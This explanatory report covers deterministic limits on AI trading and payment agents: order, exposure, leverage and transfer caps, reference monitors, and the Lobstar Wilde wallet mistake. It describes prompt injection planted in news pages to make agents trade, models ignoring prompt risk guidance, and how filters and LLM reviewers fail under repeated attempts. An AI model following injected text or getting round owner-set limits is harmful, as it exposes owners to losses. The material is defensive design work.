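# Hard-coded limits on AI agents that trade and move money

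## What is a hard limit on an AI agent that handles money?

An AI agent here means a language model that acts through software tools. The agents in this report can trade or send money, for example by buying shares in a brokerage account, betting on an event at an exchange, paying a shop by card or moving cryptocurrency out of a wallet. A hard limit is a fixed rule, such as "no single order above $2,500". Ordinary code outside the model enforces the rule by rejecting any order or payment that breaks it. Hard limits predate language models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security review of published designs for trading agents, notes that several such controls are already mandatory for conventional trading algorithms.

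Agents with this kind of access became an ordinary retail product in 2026. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all launched trading agents that year, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) said that over 150,000 customers had opened an account for an agent since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. A tool use may be only a price lookup, so this is not a count of trades. The broker also announced agents inside its own app that day, and Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that millions of users would be able to get one. The share of customers involved is still small. The Information compared the 70,000 agent accounts in early July with a customer base of 27.7 million, and found that people were mostly experimenting.

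### How a tool call becomes an order

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that lists the available tools in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Each tool has a name and a set of blanks to fill in. When the model outputs a tool's name with the blanks filled in, such as an order to buy 300 shares of a particular company, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the resulting loop, in which the agent takes in market data, draws on stored notes about earlier trades, reasons to a candidate action and passes it to a module that converts it into an order.

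What happens after the tool call depends on where the money is. At a broker, the call goes to the broker's server. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for fetching quotes for up to 20 shares, simulating an order and returning warnings, placing the order, and cancelling it. A call to the order-placing tool becomes an order in the customer's dedicated agent account, and no person sees it first if the customer has told the agent to act without asking. The list covered only shares at first, but Finder reports that agents can now also place options and crypto orders.

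A developer can similarly place its own program between a model and an exchange. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out on the outcome of real events. The models could not access the exchange directly. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a program fetched current prices and the state of the account, passed them to the model, received a decision to buy or sell, checked it and sent it to the exchange.

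Transfers from a crypto wallet often don't go through a company. The wallet's software signs a transfer with a secret key, the network carries it out, and nobody can reverse it. On 22 February 2026, a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holdings instead of the small tip it was supposed to send. Finder reports that the holdings were worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account.

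Each of these paths has at least one enforcement point, a place where code can compare the order with stored limits and refuse it. A pre-trade check is a check that runs there after the model has formed the order and before the order reaches the market.

### The terms, on one small account

An example account has $10,000 of its owner's capital. It holds 100 shares of company A, which trade at $50. It has also sold short 100 shares of company B, which trade at $20. This means the account borrowed those shares, sold them, and must buy them back later, so it gains if B falls and loses if B rises. A *position* is the amount of one instrument that an account holds or owes. This account's positions are +100 shares of A and −100 shares of B.

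The *notional* of an order or position is the full market value it controls, regardless of how much cash the trader put down. For A this is 100 × $50 = $5,000, and for B it is 100 × $20 = $2,000. With ordinary shares, the notional is close to the price paid, but with other instruments the two differ. An option to buy 100 shares of A at a fixed price until a set date might cost $150, but its notional is still $5,000.

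*Gross exposure* is the total size of all long and short positions, here $5,000 + $2,000 = $7,000. *Net exposure* is the longs minus the shorts, here $3,000. An account that is long $50,000 of A and short $50,000 of B has zero net exposure, but it can still lose heavily if A falls while B rises. *Leverage* is gross exposure divided by the account's own capital, here $7,000 / $10,000 = 0.7. Leverage above 1 means the positions total more than that capital.

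*Slippage* is the difference between the price expected when an order is sent and the actual price. If the agent sends an order for 100 shares of company C at a quote of $20.00 and pays $20.15, the slippage is 15 cents a share, or $15 in all. A *price collar* is a band around a reference price, such as 2% either side of the last trade. The code refuses any order priced outside that band.

A *loss halt* stops an agent from trading once its loss passes a threshold, without selling what it holds. If the threshold is $500 a day, the halt might take effect when the account has dropped from $10,000 to $9,480. The account still holds A and owes B, so it can go on losing money on both. A *stop-loss order* sells a position once the price falls to a trigger level, but leaves the agent free to trade again the next minute. A *kill switch* stops all of an agent's activity at once.

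### One order, step by step

Suppose the owner has stored three limits where the agent cannot write to them. No order may exceed $2,500 in notional value, leverage may not exceed 1.0, and trading halts if losses reach $500 in a day.

The agent reads the quotes and a news item about company C, then outputs a call to buy 300 shares at about $20. Before the order reaches the market, the code at the enforcement point fetches the account's positions and capital from the broker and calculates what they would be if the order went through.

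| Limit | Stored value | With the order for 300 shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notional of one order | at most $2,500 | 300 × $20 = $6,000 | refuse |
| Leverage | at most 1.0 | ($7,000 + $6,000) / $10,000 = 1.3 | refuse |
| Loss today | below $500 | $0 | pass |

Failing any one check is enough to block the order. The code sends nothing to the broker and returns the reason to the model, which is that the notional of $6,000 exceeds the $2,500 limit and the leverage of 1.3 exceeds the limit of 1.0. The model can then drop the trade or propose a smaller one. An order for 100 shares would have a notional of $2,000 and bring leverage to 0.9, so the code would send it.

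A hard limit depends on where its code gets its numbers. If the model reports the account's balance or the current price, a mistaken or manipulated model can bypass a sound rule by supplying wrong numbers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore recommends that stop-losses run on data from the broker or exchange, not on feeds that a language model has parsed.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of this check in Raven-Agent, an agent built to trade on the prediction market Polymarket. The model does less than in the example above. It supplies a probability that a contract will pay out, and code computes the stake from that. The code then applies five constraints: a cap on the notional value of each trade, a cap on total exposure, a cap on the money in contracts that depend on the same event, a stop-loss on each position, and a halt on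 opening new positions once the account has fallen too far below its peak. It also rejects orders that rely on stale data or involve contracts outside an approved list, and each rejection includes a reason that a person can audit later.

### An instruction, a reviewer or a rule

A developer who wants to keep an agent's orders small can write a check in code, but the easiest alternative is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never put more than 15% of the account into one market". The instruction changes what the model is likely to propose, but not what the tools will accept. The builder of the agent Lobstar Wilde, for example, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

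*Prediction Arena* used both prompt guidance and coded limits. The prompts included guidance on position sizing and risk, and encouraged the models to trade only where they expected a profit. Code blocked any trade that would put more than 15% of the account's value into one market, or that the account could not pay for with fees included. In describing the experiment, Wang and colleagues write that the models frequently ignored the guidance and that only the coded constraints held. A coded cap holds by construction unless the code has a bug, so the more informative finding is that the models ignored the guidance. However, every model ran with both safeguards in place, so this is an observation about how the models behaved and not a controlled comparison.

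People other than the owner can also get instructions to an agent. Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user, such as a hidden line in a web page about company C that tells any trading agent to buy. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. A database can keep commands and data apart, so that nothing in a data field ever runs as a command, but a language model predicts what comes next from a single stretch of text that includes both the owner's rule and the attacker's line. Training a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. The article recommends relying more on "deterministic (non-LLM)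 safeguards" that constrain what the system can do.

A developer can have a second model review each order before it goes out. The reviewer can detect that an order contradicts what the user asked for, or that the news item behind it looks fake, which no numerical cap can do. But the reviewer is also a language model, so David C's argument fully applies to it. If the planted text reaches the reviewer, perhaps because the first model quotes it as a reason for the trade, the attack may work on the reviewer too. And a reviewer that rejects 90% of bad orders still lets 10% through, whatever their size.

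A rule in code is the third option, and the only one that counts as a hard limit. Under the test in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of the safeguards in options-trading agents, a hard limit is a control outside the language model that applies to every order and that the agent cannot clear. One agent in the study had its advertised caps on notional and quantity in the code, but the functions that validated option orders never called them, so nothing capped an option order. The same test works for payments. Robinhood's virtual card for agents has a spending limit that only the user controls, according to Quartz (2026), and Coinbase lets users cap the size of an agent's trades.

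*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* also counts mandatory human confirmation as a control of this kind. Confirmation happens outside the model, but it relies on a person's judgement rather than a fixed rule, and it protects the account only while it stays mandatory. Robinhood's in-app agents require approval for each trade by default, but the customer can switch this off at any time.

### What "deterministic" means

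The pre-trade check can be written as a function:

decision = f(order, account state, limits)

A hard-limit check is deterministic if the same order, account state and limits always give the same decision. It does not take into account the model's reasons, the news the model read or the wording of its prompt. A language model, by contrast, usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same question.

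The code can still accept an order and later refuse an identical one if the account state, one of its three inputs, has changed in between. In the example, the agent's order for 100 shares of C went through and brought gross exposure to $9,000. If the agent sends the same order again, the code refuses it because leverage would rise to $11,000 / $10,000 = 1.1.

A hard limit can still be wrong. If the owner types $25,000 instead of $2,500, the order for 300 shares passes the notional test every time. A correctly typed limit can also be badly chosen, and a good choice is not always obvious. Zhang and colleagues call their own 15% cap a compromise. They give the example of a model that correctly estimates a 90% chance of an event when a contract that pays a dollar if it happens is priced at 60 cents. The expected profit is 30 cents on each 60 cents staked, so the owner might well want the model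 to bet more than $1,500 of a $10,000 account. The cap blocks that trade along with bad trades of the same size. It also allows any number of small bad trades. With the cap and the solvency check in force for the whole 57 days, the six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money on Kalshi.

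## Why can a limit bound the loss however the order came about?

A pre-trade check doesn't depend on why an order was made, so its guarantee holds whatever the reason. If the code accepts only orders that keep the account within its limits, every order that reaches the market keeps it within them, whether the model reasoned well, misread a balance or followed text that an attacker planted. The owner therefore doesn't need a list of the ways a model can go wrong.

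A cap on transfers is the simplest case. Suppose an owner lets an agent send at most $200 a day. Code outside the model keeps a running total S of what the agent has sent today, starting from zero. When the agent asks to send an amount x, the code approves the request only if x is positive and

S + x ≤ 200

It then adds x to S. An approved transfer leaves S at $200 or less, and a refused one leaves S unchanged, so S cannot pass $200 however many requests the agent makes. The test that x is positive is needed because a request to send −$500 would otherwise lower S and allow another $500 in transfers.

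David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. Their monitor checks each action against everything the agent has done so far, and allows it only if its target, type and budget use are all within what the operator has authorised. They prove that any sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the operator's rules. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, which may be prompt-injected, backdoored or deliberately breaking the rules. The proof checker Lean 4 verified the core of the argument, but it cannot verify that a real system matches the assumptions. The budget in their theorem covers a whole run, and they leave limits per time window as an extension. For a daily cap, the reasoning about S applies to one day at a time.

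### Anderson's reference monitor

The idea is about fifty years older than trading agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could keep both secret and unclassified data on one shared computer. Users with different clearances would write and run their own programs on it, and any of these users might be hostile. The operating system was supposed to keep them apart, but operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions. Much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a single flaw could give an attacker access to everything. Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate that much code.

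Anderson's solution was to stop relying on most of it. A small component, the reference monitor, would check every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user was allowed to do, and block anything not on the list. He set three requirements. The monitor must always run, even for the operating system's own programs. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a monitor that a program can change. And it must be small enough for people to show that it is correct by analysing and testing it. He credited the underlying ideas to Lampson, to Graham and Denning, and to others.

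Similarly, nobody can read through the billions of numbers in a trading agent's language model and confirm that it will never output a ruinous order, but a person can check the few lines of code that compare S + x with 200. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions, built around a small core whose properties are mathematically proved. The core checks each tool call and deducts from the agent's quota before the tool runs. If it handles one call at a time, two calls in quick succession can't spend the same allowance. The proof does not cover everything around the core. For example, if a rule requires a person's approval, the core can confirm that an approval exists, but not that the person judged correctly.

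*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) analyses agents as if they were operating systems. It concludes that an instruction in the prompt cannot serve as a reference monitor, and that using a second model as the monitor solves only part of the problem.

Anderson called the reference monitor a device for the "containment of programs in execution", and other parts of the system had to establish who could do what. A transfer cap contains an agent in the same sense, but the owner still has to choose the $200 limit.

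### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only monitors a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break a rule. For a trading agent, each step is an order or a payment. The code usually refuses the order and lets the agent continue instead of terminating it, but Schneider argues that also allowing this does not change which rules are enforceable.

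Such a mechanism has a record of the steps so far and the step about to happen, but no information about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that it can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Each breach of such a rule happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, a rule is a safety property if, for every complete history σ that breaks it, there is some i such that every possible continuation of σ[..i], the first i steps of σ, also breaks it.

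"Never send more than $200 in a day" is a rule of this kind. If the agent sends $120, then $60, then $50, the third transfer brings the day's total to $230, and no later transfer can bring it back under the limit. The code can calculate this before the $50 is sent, but it needs the history of earlier transfers as well as the current request. Basin et al. (2012), summarising Schneider's result, count history-based access rules among the enforceable ones.

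"Trade wisely" is not a rule of this kind on its most natural readings. If it means "make a profit in the end", an account that is $900 down on Monday may be up by Friday, so no run of losses proves the rule was broken while there is money left to trade. If it means "pick better trades than the alternatives", the code would have to compare what happened with what would have happened under other trades. On a more modest reading, "place only orders that are reasonable given what was known at the time", a breach would happen at a definite step, but somebody would have to write a test of reasonableness that code can compute from the order and the account state.

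*Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring what agents do to the outside world, argues that any yes-or-no monitor will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through, because whether an action is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A dollar cap does both, since one set between $150 and $300 refuses a sound payment of $300 and passes a fraudulent one of $150. But with a cap, the owner knows beforehand how large a fraudulent payment can get. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, finds a similar gap across the field, where most existing systems verify that single actions are safe but none reliably extends this to whole tasks at scale.

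Schneider also gives the example of a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, a check that only refuses orders cannot make an agent sell a falling share. To force the sale, the code must place the order itself, as a stop-loss does. David and colleagues note that monitors that can edit a program's actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

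A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, because it can only prevent what it controls. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. Similarly, code can't guarantee that "this account never loses more than $500", because it can refuse orders but can't stop prices from moving. It can enforce "no new orders once the loss reaches $500", which is why the loss halt in the earlier example could take effect with the account already down $520.

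Schneider also showed that monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once. The owner can therefore write and test a transfer cap and a leverage limit separately. Adding a stricter rule never breaks an existing one, but it may block orders that the owner wanted. At the extreme, a cap of $0 would satisfy every rule against overspending but make the agent useless.

### Four conditions

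The argument that a limit bounds the loss has four premises. The first three apply to money the assumptions that Anderson and Schneider made about programs, and the fourth concerns the choice of limit.

1. *Every path to the money passes the check.* Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. An agent may similarly be able to pay by card, by bank transfer and from a crypto wallet, and a cap on the card says nothing about the wallet. David and colleagues add that the check must come before the action, and that a refused action must have no other way to go ahead. The order matters especially for payments, because, as *Kairos* points out, an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent.

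2. *The agent cannot alter the rule.* This covers the running total as well as the stored limit. If the agent can reset S to zero, the number 200 can stay untouched and the cap still fails. Schneider's condition is that the program must have no write access to either the monitor's rules or its record of the current state.

3. *The account state is true.* Code that adds x to a false total computes the wrong answer correctly. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests rules that span several tool calls, finds that rules with more context can separate harmful from harmless sequences better, but that they then depend on records an attacker may be able to write into. It treats the integrity of those records as a prerequisite. For a daily cap, this means counting transfers from the bank's or network's own records and not from the agent's notes.

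4. *The limited quantity really bounds the loss.* A transfer of $200 can't cost the sender more than $200 and the fees. A share bought without borrowing can't cost more than its price. A short sale has no such ceiling. If 100 shares sold short at $20 rise to $60, the loss is $4,000 on a position whose notional was $2,000 when the agent opened it, and selling options can also cost many times the cash received. A cap on the wrong quantity can hold perfectly while the account is ruined.

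A proof about the code cannot show that the owner chose the right rule. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, proposes that a model translate a firm's written trading policy into formal rules and that a proof checker approve or reject each order. The design rightly assumes that the trading model is already compromised. The preprint identifies the translation as the main vulnerability, because an attacker who corrupts the translated rule can get bad orders approved with a valid proof.

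### A filter that stops 99% of attacks

A filter tries to recognise bad requests, often by passing the text to another model. Suppose one stops 99% of them, and an attacker makes 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Better filters delay the problem. Rashie mentions a filter that blocks 99.9% of non-compliant trades. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

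The filter alone also doesn't limit how much a successful attack can take. If the account holds $10,000 and one transfer can empty it, the attacker needs to get through only once. With a $200 daily cap and no filter, all 100 attempts together can take at most $200 that day. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A cap inside the payment tool reduces that worst case, because even an attacker with direct access to the tool can't send more than $200 a day.

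The 63% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and in real attacks they usually aren't. An attacker might send the same text 100 times to a filter that always treats it the same way, or might vary the text so that each version probes a different weakness. If each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of passing, one passes on average whether or not the attempts are independent, but the chance that at least one passes can be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

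| How the 100 attempts are related | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All pass or fail together | 1% | 1 |
| Independent | 63% | 1 |
| Exactly one always passes | 100% | 1 |

The 1% is doubtful too, because a developer measures a filter against a set of test attacks, while an attacker can study the refusals and write an attack that wasn't in the set. So 63% is an illustration, and neither an upper nor a lower bound for a real system. Calculating the maximum loss under the cap requires no probabilities because it assumes that every attempt succeeds.

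The filter is still worth having. With both safeguards in place and independent attempts in a single day, the expected loss is at most 63% of $200, or about $127. The filter can also stop a fraudulent payment of $150 that the cap would allow. Because the cap is daily, the most that can be lost in total is $200 multiplied by the number of days until someone steps in, or $6,000 if nobody notices the attack for 30 days.

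### Lobstar Wilde

A large loss can happen without an attacker. The trading bot Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holdings of a token on 22 February 2026, apparently by mistake. Its builder, Nik Pash, first suspected an injection but then ruled it out, according to pashpashpash's post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

By that account, strangers had created a cryptocurrency named after the bot and given its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The bot got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. Then an overlong tool name crashed its session, and Pash had to start a new one. The bot read its old conversations and resumed the habit, but it no longer had a record of the 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency), then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus,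 the bot bought about $300 worth of its token. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for what it had just bought, and sent them.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* attributes the transfer to a different error, a slip of three decimal places that turned 52,439 tokens into 52,439,000. Pash's explanation better fits the fact that the bot sent its whole balance, since a decimal slip would have matched that amount only by coincidence.

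Sources disagree about the size of the loss. In a post quoted by HodlFM (2026), the bot said that it meant to send four dollars and sent "a quarter million dollars". It probably meant four SOL. Finance Magnates also puts the transfer at roughly $250,000, while Pash puts it at roughly $450,000 and HodlFM gives a market value of $441,788 at the time of the transfer. These figures multiply the number of tokens by a price that few buyers were willing to pay for so many. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

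A $200 cap on transfers would have blocked this one at any of those valuations. It would also have blocked the $300 gift that the bot intended, so an owner who wanted the gifts to continue would have needed a higher cap, such as $500, which would still have stopped the mistaken transfer. The model would also have learned from the refusal that the tokens were worth far more than $300, which it didn't know. It might then have corrected itself, or it might have tried to send the same tokens in about 900 smaller transfers, which only a cap on the daily total would have stopped.

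The cap would have worked only if the code had looked up the value of the tokens itself. The model treated the 52 million tokens as worth about $300, so a cap based on that figure would have allowed the transfer. A cap that counted only SOL would also have allowed it. Pash had in effect set a limit by putting only $50,000 into the wallet, but the tokens came from strangers, so his deposit did not limit what the bot could give away.

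A transfer cap could have limited the loss from Lobstar Wilde's mistake, because it runs before the wallet signs. It would have had to control the signing key from somewhere the bot couldn't reach, since Pash had let the bot edit its own files. Finder argues that account safeguards such as spending limits and manual approval would not have stopped the bot, because it wasn't a customer of the platforms that offer them and the mistake happened before anyone could react. A broker's limits don't apply to a private wallet, but a developer can build a cap without a broker. Speed is a problem only for safeguards that depend on a person noticing in time, such as an activity feed.

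## How do caps on size, exposure, leverage and daily loss work?

A transfer cap only has to count the money that has left the account. A trading agent can also lose money by buying too much of one stock, borrowing to buy more, trading so often that the costs add up, or continuing to trade on a day of heavy losses, and no single cap covers all of these.

In the table below, N is the notional value of the new order. E is the account's capital, which is its cash plus the market value of its holdings, minus what it owes. Positions and exposures are what they would be if the order went through.

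| Limit | The code accepts the order if | Data it needs | Loss it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notional per order | N ≤ cap | Current price | At most N on a purchase made with the account's own cash |
| Position per instrument | Units held × price ≤ cap | Position, open orders and price for that instrument | The loss on what the account holds of that instrument at one time |
| Gross exposure | Longs + shorts ≤ cap | All positions, open orders and prices | m × cap if every price moves against the account by a fraction m |
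| Net exposure | Longs − shorts is between −cap and +cap | The same | m × cap if all prices rise or fall together by m |
| Leverage | (Longs + shorts) / E ≤ cap | The same, plus cash and debts | At leverage 3, prices must move 33% against the account to wipe out its capital |
| Rolling trade volume | Notional traded in the last 24 hours + N ≤ cap | Time and notional of every trade | Trading costs of c × cap, if each trade costs a fraction c |
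| Order rate | Orders in the last minute + 1 ≤ cap | Time of every order | Together with a cap on N, the amount at stake before a person can react |
| Loss halt | E at the start of the day − E < threshold | Both values of E, adjusted for deposits and withdrawals | Losses from new trades after the threshold, but not losses on existing positions |
| Drawdown halt | (Highest E so far − E) / highest E < threshold | A record of E, adjusted in the same way | The same, for losses spread over many days |
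| Permitted instruments | The instrument is on the list | The list | Nothing alone, but it keeps m and c close to what the owner assumed |

A cap on notional misses some mistakes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the US securities regulator's rule for brokers, gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters 2 shares at $2,000.00. Both orders have a notional of $4,000, so only a check on the price can catch the error. A faulty price can also defeat the cap. If the code reads a $20 share as costing 2 cents, an order for 100,000 shares appears to be worth $2,000. A second cap, on the number of units, would stop it. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of UK legislation on algorithmic trading by investment firms, requires both caps.

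The code also has to check changes to existing orders. Otherwise an agent could place an order for 10 shares and then edit it to 10,000. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures trade association, recommends checking size, position and price on both new and changed orders. It also recommends blocking any order in an instrument that has no size limit. Similarly, an empty list of permitted instruments should mean that the agent may trade nothing, as it does in Agentic Trading's *Risk Controls*, the documentation of a platform for running trading agents (unrelated to the survey of the same name).

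Some builders cap the number of positions an agent can hold. Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents, let each of its four agents hold up to five positions at a time. The company's study of its own agents, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026), reports that this limit held in 23 of 24 runs. A cap on the number of positions limits the money at stake only if another cap limits the size of each position.

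### Counting orders that have not gone through yet

An agent can exceed a position cap if the code ignores orders that haven't filled yet. Suppose a position in company C may not exceed $2,500. C trades at $20.50, and the agent sends an order to buy 100 shares at no more than $20. While that order waits in the market, the agent sends an identical one. If the code counts only shares already bought, it calculates that each order would raise the position from zero to $2,000, so it allows both. When the price falls to $20, both orders can fill, leaving the account with $4,000 of C.

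A position limit should treat every open order as if it had already filled. For a purchase, the code adds the new order and all open purchases to the shares held. For a sale, it subtracts the new order and all open sales from the shares held. It must not let open sales offset open purchases, because the market may fill only one side. FIA recommends including open orders in position limits, and *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to count orders as soon as they send them.

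One commenter asked the SEC to let brokers count only executed trades. The SEC refused because an account can quickly take on a lot of exposure through rapid orders. But it accepted that some strategies fill only a small share of their orders, and it allows brokers to discount open orders if a risk model supports this and they keep checking the model's accuracy. With a discount, the cap no longer guarantees that exposure stays within the limit, because the broker is estimating how many orders will fill. An agent that places a few dozen orders a day hardly needs a discount. According to Wang and colleagues, Raven-Agent mostly avoids the problem by sending fill-or-kill orders, which either fill completely at once or lapse, so none stay open.

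The code should also reserve capacity before it sends an order. If it sends first and records afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves an order in the market that no total includes. A safe sequence is as follows:

1. Check the order against the cap, counting everything already reserved.
2. Add the order to the reserved total.
3. Send it to the broker.
4. When the broker confirms a fill, move the amount from the reserved total to the position. When the broker confirms a rejection or cancellation, release it.

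If the broker doesn't reply, the order may still have arrived. The code should keep counting it against the cap until it can look the order up in the broker's records. This may block some permissible orders for a few minutes, but it won't let the agent exceed the cap.

Steps 1 and 2 have to happen as one indivisible operation. If two orders for $2,000 arrive together and the code checks both before it reserves either, both pass. Handling requests one at a time prevents this, and *Agenra* protects an agent's quota the same way.

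An owner with several agents or accounts also has to add up their exposure. Agentic Trading leaves this to the owner, and its documentation warns that two agents that each put 10% of the account into bitcoin create a 20% position. Adding up exposure is harder across brokers, because one broker can't see the client's account at another. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2019) accepts that a broker can check position or margin limits only on a "best efforts" basis when a client trades through several systems.

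A fixed split enforces a total limit without any communication between the accounts. In the SEC's example, a broker gives a customer a total limit of $1,000,000 across five exchanges by setting a limit of $200,000 at each. An unused limit at one exchange doesn't allow the broker to raise the limit at another. The customer therefore can't exceed the total even by reaching all five limits, but a customer who trades on only one exchange can use just a fifth of it. A shared counter makes the whole limit available at any exchange, but every order then depends on being able to reach the counter.

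### Why a cap should not reset at midnight

A trading limit of $50,000 per calendar day still allows an agent to trade $100,000 in three minutes. The agent can trade $50,000 at 23:58 and another $50,000 at 00:01, because the total resets at midnight.

With a rolling window, the code adds up the trades of the preceding 24 hours each time an order arrives. At 00:01 the total is still $50,000, so the code refuses any purchase until 23:58 that evening. The total for any 24-hour period can't exceed the cap, because the code counts all the earlier trades in that period before accepting the last one. A rolling window requires a record of when each trade happened. If that isn't available, the owner can halve the cap and keep the midnight reset. Any 24-hour period touches at most two calendar days, so a cap of $25,000 per day allows at most $50,000 in 24 hours.

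Loss halts have the same weakness. Agentic Trading measures the daily loss from midnight UTC and by default halts the agent once it has lost 5% of the day's starting capital. An agent with $10,000 could lose 4.9% just before midnight and 4.9% of the rest just after, about $956 in all, without triggering the halt. The platform's drawdown halt covers part of this gap by stopping the agent when the account is 15% below its highest value ever. An agent losing 4.9% a day would reach that limit on the fourth day.

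The platform counts losses on positions the agent still holds as well as on those it has sold. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the halt by never selling a losing position. The loss formula also has to adjust for deposits and withdrawals. Without that adjustment, a $2,000 withdrawal from a $10,000 account counts as a 20% drawdown, and a $1,000 deposit can hide a $1,000 loss.

### The most an account can lose in a day

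An example account holds $20,000 in shares and $20,000 in cash. It is long-only, so it may sell only shares it holds, and unlevered, so it may buy only with its own cash. Both restrictions matter for the calculation because short sales and sold options can lose more than the account put into them. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* describes a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options and was wiped out by an 18% price spike in 2018. The fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more.

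For the long-only account, four numbers are enough:

- H is the value of the shares held at the start of the day.
- V is the most that the code lets the agent trade that day, counting purchases and sales.
- m is the worst fall of any holding, measured from the start of the day or, for shares bought later, from the market price at the time of purchase.
- c is the cost of trading as a fraction of the amount traded, including fees and slippage.

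The shares held at the start can lose at most mH, whether the agent keeps them or sells them during the day. The agent can buy at most V of other shares, and these can lose at most mV. Trading costs come to at most cV. Therefore:

loss ≤ m(H + V) + cV

With H = $20,000, V = $50,000, m = 10% and c = 1%, the loss is at most 0.10 × $70,000 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $7,500.

The agent would lose that much only if it repeatedly bought shares just before they fell 10%, sold them after the fall, and then did the same with other shares. A bound still has to cover this unlikely case, because an attacker who controls what the agent reads may be able to arrange part of it.

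The formula is still somewhat pessimistic. The account has only $20,000 in cash, so the agent must sell assets to fund any purchases beyond that, and those sales also count towards V. It can therefore buy at most $35,000 and sell $15,000, which lowers the bound to 0.10 × $55,000 + $500 = $6,000. The simpler formula can be used without knowing how much cash the account holds.

### Why a position cap is not enough

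Suppose the owner drops the cap on volume and instead allows at most $2,500 in any one company. The agent buys $2,500 of C, sells it, and buys it again. At a cost of 1% per trade, each round trip loses $50. After 100 round trips the account has lost $5,000, even though the price of C never moved and the position never exceeded its cap. Without a limit on V, the formula allows the loss to grow until the account is empty. Zhang and colleagues' models likewise kept losing money under a 15% position cap that held throughout.

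Trading costs can turn a slightly profitable agent into a losing one. The busiest of the four agents that Naja and colleagues studied closed 1,507 positions in six and a half months and lost an average of 0.043% on each. Most of these trades were simulated, with a fee of 0.09% per round trip. Without the fee, the agent would have made about 0.05% per trade.

A position cap can also fail to limit the loss on a single company. If the cap applies to market value, the agent can buy more as the price falls. Suppose the agent holds $2,500 of C, the most the cap allows, and the price halves. The position is now worth $1,250, so the agent may buy another $1,250 of C. If it keeps buying back up to the cap, it loses $1,250 each time the price halves. After four halvings it has lost $5,000, twice the cap. The code can prevent this by applying the cap to the position's market value or the amount paid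 for it, whichever is larger.

The cap is still useful because it limits the loss from a single bad surprise. If one company collapses overnight, a $2,500 position loses at most $2,500. Without a cap, the agent might have had the whole account in that company.

### Choosing the number

An owner can start from the largest loss they could tolerate in a day, L, and solve the formula for the volume cap:

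V ≤ (L − mH) / (m + c)

If the owner of the $40,000 account can tolerate losing $3,000, and m and c are 10% and 1% as before, V is at most ($3,000 − $2,000) / 0.11, or about $9,090. If they can tolerate losing only $2,000, V is zero, because the shares already in the account could lose that much with no trades. A cap on new trades can't help such an owner, who needs to hold fewer shares. With $10,000 in shares instead of $20,000, an owner who can tolerate losing $3,000 could allow about $18,180 of trading.

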